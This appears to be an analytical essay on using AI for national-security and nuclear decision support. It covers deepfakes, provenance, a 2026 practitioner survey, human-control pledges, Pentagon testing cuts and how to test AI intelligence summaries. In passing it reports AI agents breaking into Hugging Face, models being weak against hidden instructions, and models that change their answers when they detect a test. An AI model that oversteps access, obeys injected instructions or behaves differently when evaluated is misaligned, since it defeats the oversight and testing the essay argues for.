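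Even a perfect record proves only where a file came from. During the Iran war, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The pictures were real but the voice was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. His office could truthfully have signed the video as its own. A detailed record might have disclosed the artificial voice, but someone who checked only the signature would not have found out about it.

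A valid signature also does not rule out physical decoys like the inflatable tanks used in 1944. A satellite company can sign a picture of such decoys, and the signature will be valid because the satellite did photograph what was there.

### Authenticated channels and a second source

The Rubio impersonation would have failed against anyone who called the State Department on a number already on file. Signal encrypts messages, but anyone can choose a display name, so encryption does not show who sent them. Calling back works however good the fake voice is, so it is a more reliable defence than listening for flaws. An official social media account is a weaker check, since ISD reports that someone apparently hacked a Pakistani government account during the 2025 fighting.

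Hotlines serve the same purpose between adversaries. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and chose written messages over speech to avoid misunderstandings. India and Pakistan have a direct line between their heads of military operations, who agreed by telephone on 10 May 2025 to stop fighting. Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, so Asif could not easily have rung his counterpart in 2016, and Israel had to correct him on Twitter. A hotline lets a leader confirm who is speaking, but the speaker may still lie, and the call may go unanswered.

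Requiring a second source protects against an isolated fake if that source is independent. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited three articles for the Truth Social story, all from the Pravda network, and a staff that only counted references would have considered the claim well supported. Software could help by tracing articles back to the earliest version and counting copies as one source.

The second source also has to confirm the same claim. In March 2026 several reliable reports confirmed that Iran had attacked American bases in the Gulf. None confirmed that the radar in Qatar was destroyed, but a model summarising them with the Tehran Times picture could easily have written that multiple sources reported that the radar was destroyed. A useful rule would require summaries to link each source to the statement it supports and to flag for the leader any statement that rests on only one source.

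### Dismissing genuine evidence

People who know that fakes are common can also reject the truth. PolitiFact reports that an account on X accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of crowds in Tehran, but the picture was authentic. President Trump's unsupported remark about the missile fragments at Minab was similar. Such doubt helps anyone facing awkward evidence, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

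Some of the doubt is rational. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a strike killed civilians, and that if it did, photographs of the dead would appear 60% of the time. When forgery was difficult, such photographs might have appeared in only 2% of cases without any deaths, so seeing them would raise the leader's estimate to about 77%. If forgery is so easy that they appear in 30% of such cases, the same photographs raise it to only 18%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how easy forgery weakens every genuine photograph as evidence, including those that nobody has questioned.

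An official who wants to dismiss a picture as fake can also find a detector result to support the claim. The two commercial detectors that caught the most fakes in VendorBench-100 wrongly flagged 14% and 10% of the real images. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would call a genuine picture fake 22% of the time, and trying more detectors would raise that chance. A staff can guard against this by deciding which tests to use, and what result would count, before it knows whether the picture helps or embarrasses its side.

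## Surveys and official rules: what practitioners and governments ask for

A staff can choose its own tests for a suspicious picture, but official rules determine whether anyone has to test the AI system that summarises it for a leader. Those rules have changed considerably since 2025. A 2026 American survey gives some idea of what practitioners want them to cover.

### What 111 practitioners fear

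Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The survey had more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the group included retired generals and former senior appointees.

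Respondents worried most about speed when they ranked the risks of military AI, and 62% put decision cycles too fast for human command in their top three. Fifty-one percent rated AI-enabled information operations a high or critical threat to national leaders' decisions. Among particular kinds of operation, 55% put "synthetic intelligence products" that influence analysis in their top three.

That phrase could mean a forged report from an adversary or a faulty summary from the user's own model. The question was about hostile operations, which suggests forgeries, but respondents may have read it either way. The difference matters because provenance records help only against forgeries. Respondents also saw promise in the same kind of work, with 73% naming intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI.

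Nearly everyone (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this leaves open what information those humans would see first. A subgroup of 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, answered further questions about this. Half of them thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, while 21% took a positive view. Mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings were among the top three risks for 62%, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure.

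Many respondents also wrote that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what suppliers tell it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentage for this complaint because it comes from open-ended answers. They used language models to find recurring themes in those answers, then checked the results by reading the full text. Intelligence staff should check an AI synthesis in roughly the same way. Respondents also preferred testing to any other safeguard against an AI catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the share who rated it effective as 79% in one place and 74% in another, perhaps because one figure leaves out people who were unsure.

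### Who answered, and who paid

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and referrals from participants, and offered $150 to everyone who finished the survey. People who worry about AI, or find it interesting, were probably more likely to accept. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and hosts a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A sponsor's interests can still affect which subjects a survey focuses on, and a good part of this one concerned loss of control and human extinction.

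In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general say the sample size was designed to keep the group from leaning too far either way. Size cannot ensure that, because even a large sample can be drawn from a single network. The answers to a question about the speed of AI development are better evidence of balance, with 32% leaning towards safety, 29% towards speed and 38% wanting a balance between the two.

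Selection bias could affect some of the results more than others. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 107 wanted humans to make nuclear-use decisions. That would be a minority view among the 350 people invited only if fewer than 29% of the non-respondents shared it, which is hard to believe. The 51% who saw a serious threat from information operations would be a minority of those invited if slightly fewer than half of the non-respondents agreed with them. Neither result extends to other countries, since all the respondents were based in the United States. They also answered before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they might be more worried now.

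### What airmen say about trusting AI

The US Air Force's plans depend increasingly on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) says that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. People can be comfortable with a system, or trust it, even if it does not work.

Some of the most confident statements about trust come from people who sell the technology. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel about defence against drones, where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, said trust was crucial when crews have only seconds to react. He expects people to approve each step at first and eventually to start the process and take no further part in it. Crews can at least judge such a weapon by whether it brings down the drones.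 *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, wants simulations and exercises to build operators' trust in the drones that will fly alongside fighter jets. Exercises suit that purpose well because operators can see for themselves when a drone fails.

Luke Cropsey, who led the Air Force's work on battle networks, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for limiting AI to narrow uses in which operators still have a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. An experienced planner can tell when a tanker route looks too long, but nobody has the same feel for whether a 67% chance of a North Korean launch is too high. By Cropsey's standard, assessing enemy intent is therefore a poor use of AI, or at least one that needs other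 checks.

Politicians and former officials disagree about how far to trust AI. Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force cadets in May 2026 not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Two months later, Kendall compared machines with human operators and said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). An airman could reasonably follow both if tests showed which tasks the machine does better.

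### Pledges of human control

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

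These requirements can usefully be judged by whether they set a test that a system could fail. The Lima promise sets a limited one. A machine that could launch missiles without a person would fail, and ruling out such a machine has some value, even though no outsider can inspect Chinese or American command systems to check. But an AI system whose synthesis misled a president into ordering a launch would pass, because a human made the decision.

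The joint promise of 2022 is wider because it also covers "informing". An unchecked summary that reached a president would arguably break the promise. But the three governments did not define involvement, and an officer who glances at a summary and forwards it is involved in some sense. RSIS's *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, calls such "human-in-the-loop" language vague and asks governments to define the exact nature and degree of human involvement. They could do so with an exercise that includes a false AI-written warning. The arrangement would fail if nobody caught the warning before it reached the person playing the president.

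In July 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved legislation that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Under the approved legislation, an AI model could still help write the list of options from which the president chooses.

### The 2023 declaration, NATO and Britain

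The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to more staff work. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised version that November, which dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

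States that endorse the declaration agree to give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it within those uses throughout its life. They also agree to train users in each system's limits, partly to reduce automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. NATO adopted very similar principles on uses and testing in 2021, and its 2024 strategy calls for testing arrangements across the alliance. Britain's Ministry of Defence turned comparable principles into internal rules in November 2024, in a directive called JSP 936.

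All three require testing, but none sets a common pass mark. The declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing, and each government decides what that means. A single maximum error rate would make little sense for systems as different as a mine-hunting drone and a payroll program. Governments could still require whoever approves a system to write down the highest acceptable error rate for its job before testing starts. Otherwise, the approver could decide afterwards that a disappointing result is acceptable.

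A general-purpose chatbot seems to fail the requirement for well-defined uses, because staff can use the same portal to rewrite a travel claim and to assess Chinese intentions. CSET similarly warns that flexible systems without clear uses or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse. A ministry can meet the requirement by approving a model only for named tasks, such as translating intercepted messages, and testing it on each one.

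### The Pentagon now counts testing among the obstacles

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles contain the same language about well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Its most detailed policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing before troops receive a system, but it applies to weapons, so it does not cover a model that only summarises intelligence.

Since then the department has given more priority to speed. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 for the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to be eliminated (Department of War, 2026). A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so the security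 rules that Congress has written into law remain in force. The strategy also calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

In a speech that month, Hegseth described the same policy, saying that barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", as reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Treating slow testing as a risk is reasonable and does not have to mean less testing, since a department could hire more testers. But halving the test office makes it harder to believe that this is what the policy means.

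The strategy does set some criteria that a system could fail to meet. Officials must measure how quickly each project delivers, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, and future funding depends mainly on the last two. Heavy use is a poor sign of accuracy, particularly since people in experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them. Officials also had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. In the speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully.

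Taken literally, that standard is demanding and close to what a leader would want from an AI synthesis. But both the strategy and the speech link objectivity to removing ideological bias, and a model could pass a test of political neutrality while still counting one informant as two sources.

In May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that the war on Iran had shown the power of AI-enabled warfare. He wrote that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. At the time, however, the department had not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

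In June, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI even faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, his memorandum also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and faster access to leading models for intelligence analysts. Congress has moved somewhat in the opposite direction by including a standard framework for assessing models in the 2026 defence act. That framework could supply the missing pass marks if the officials who write it include them.

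### What Georgetown's researchers recommend

CSET makes five recommendations for commanders who use AI decision support. They concern the operational level of war, where commanders run campaigns, but most would apply equally to a staff that briefs a president. The last column of the table gives possible pass marks, but these figures are not from CSET.

| CSET's recommendation | Who or what could fail | A possible pass mark |
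|---|---|---|
| Set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system | A particular use | No summary informs a nuclear alert until an officer has opened every report it cites |
| Train operators, with exams for those in lethal operations | The operator | Rejects 9 of 10 planted errors and accepts 9 of 10 correct answers |
| Certify units regularly and share their performance data | The unit together with its system | Repeats the same exercise after every model update, with no rise in missed errors |
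| Appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit | Nothing directly | None, unless the officer can switch the system off |
| Record system flaws and user mistakes | Nothing directly | Fewer than an agreed number of serious errors per 1,000 summaries |

Regular certification is the most valuable of the five, because it tests people and software together and repeats the test when either changes. It might have caught the kind of error the crew made on the *Vincennes*. But it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 30-day target. A unit that receives a new model every month or two would need certifying just as often, or it would spend much of its time using a model it had not been tested with.

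CSET recommends exams for people involved in lethal operations. That would include an officer who approves a strike on one building but perhaps not an analyst who tells a president that war is coming, even though the analyst's mistake could kill far more people.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from real use without incident records. The Senate could count the false missile warnings before June 1980 because the warning centres had kept track of them. Records of AI errors would need to include near misses that an officer caught and the total number of summaries the system produced to be as useful. Officers will report their own mistakes only if doing so does not end their careers.

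### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's strategy rests on the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Delay can do harm, because an enemy with faster planning can strike first, and a staff that keeps using an old model while testing a new one is left with the old one's weaknesses, such as poorer resistance to hidden instructions.

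The people AI would assist also make mistakes. In an Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel and AI tools from six companies planned responses to the same military problems. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans were viable. For the best tool, 97% were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The tools could produce plans in under a minute, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. One lieutenant in the experiment said she had been sceptical of such technology but found the tools user-friendly and a good starting point.

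That is a large difference, but the comparison favoured the machine. The 97% comes from the best of six tools, and picking the winner afterwards makes any group look better. The winning company had cleaned up all the data beforehand. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and some of those people lacked experience with the equipment. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for real operations. An expert can also check a plan's details, such as fuel and weapons, far more easily than a forecast of an enemy's intentions.

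An earlier round of the same series was less favourable. The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the tools' plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the tools' accuracy in that round as on par with people's. Both accounts can be true if people made as many mistakes, perhaps of a different kind.

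These experiments support using AI to draft plans and show that there is time to check the drafts. If a tool takes one minute and an officer spends ten minutes looking for errors, the staff still finishes eight minutes sooner than people did without AI.

Whether to test a system before using it at all depends on the job. Let v be the value lost for each month of delay, t the length of the test in months, q the chance that the system has a serious flaw, d the chance that the test would find it, and H the harm the flaw would do. Testing first is worthwhile when

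q × d × H > v × t

Suppose a test takes one month, the system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the test would find half of such flaws. Testing first is worthwhile only if the flaw would do more than 20 times as much harm as a month's delay. A flaw in a tool for drafting routine letters would do less harm than that, so the Pentagon is right to hand the tool out quickly. An air base that loses aircraft to drones every night might also be right to accept a barely tested defence, because each month of waiting does so much damage. In peacetime, a system used to tell a president whether an attack is under way is far above the threshold, because a month without it does little harm and a false warning could start a war. Hegseth's claim is true for some uses and false for others, so CSET's advice to set limits by context makes more sense than one rule for everything.

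The test need not take long either. If a system makes no serious error in 300 independent trials, its true error rate on similar cases is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model can summarise 300 crisis files in an afternoon. Testing officers and the model together takes longer, but if each file needs an hour, eight teams could finish in a working week, well within the Pentagon's 30 days. Other teams could work through the same files without the model, since it would be unfair to set a pass mark for the model and none for the people it assists.

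Writing the files is the slow part. They must include duplicated sources, lost caveats and forgeries as well as honest reports, and they must look like ordinary work, because models can change their answers when told they are being tested. A ministry could write the files before the next model comes out, keep them secret from suppliers, and replace some with each new release.
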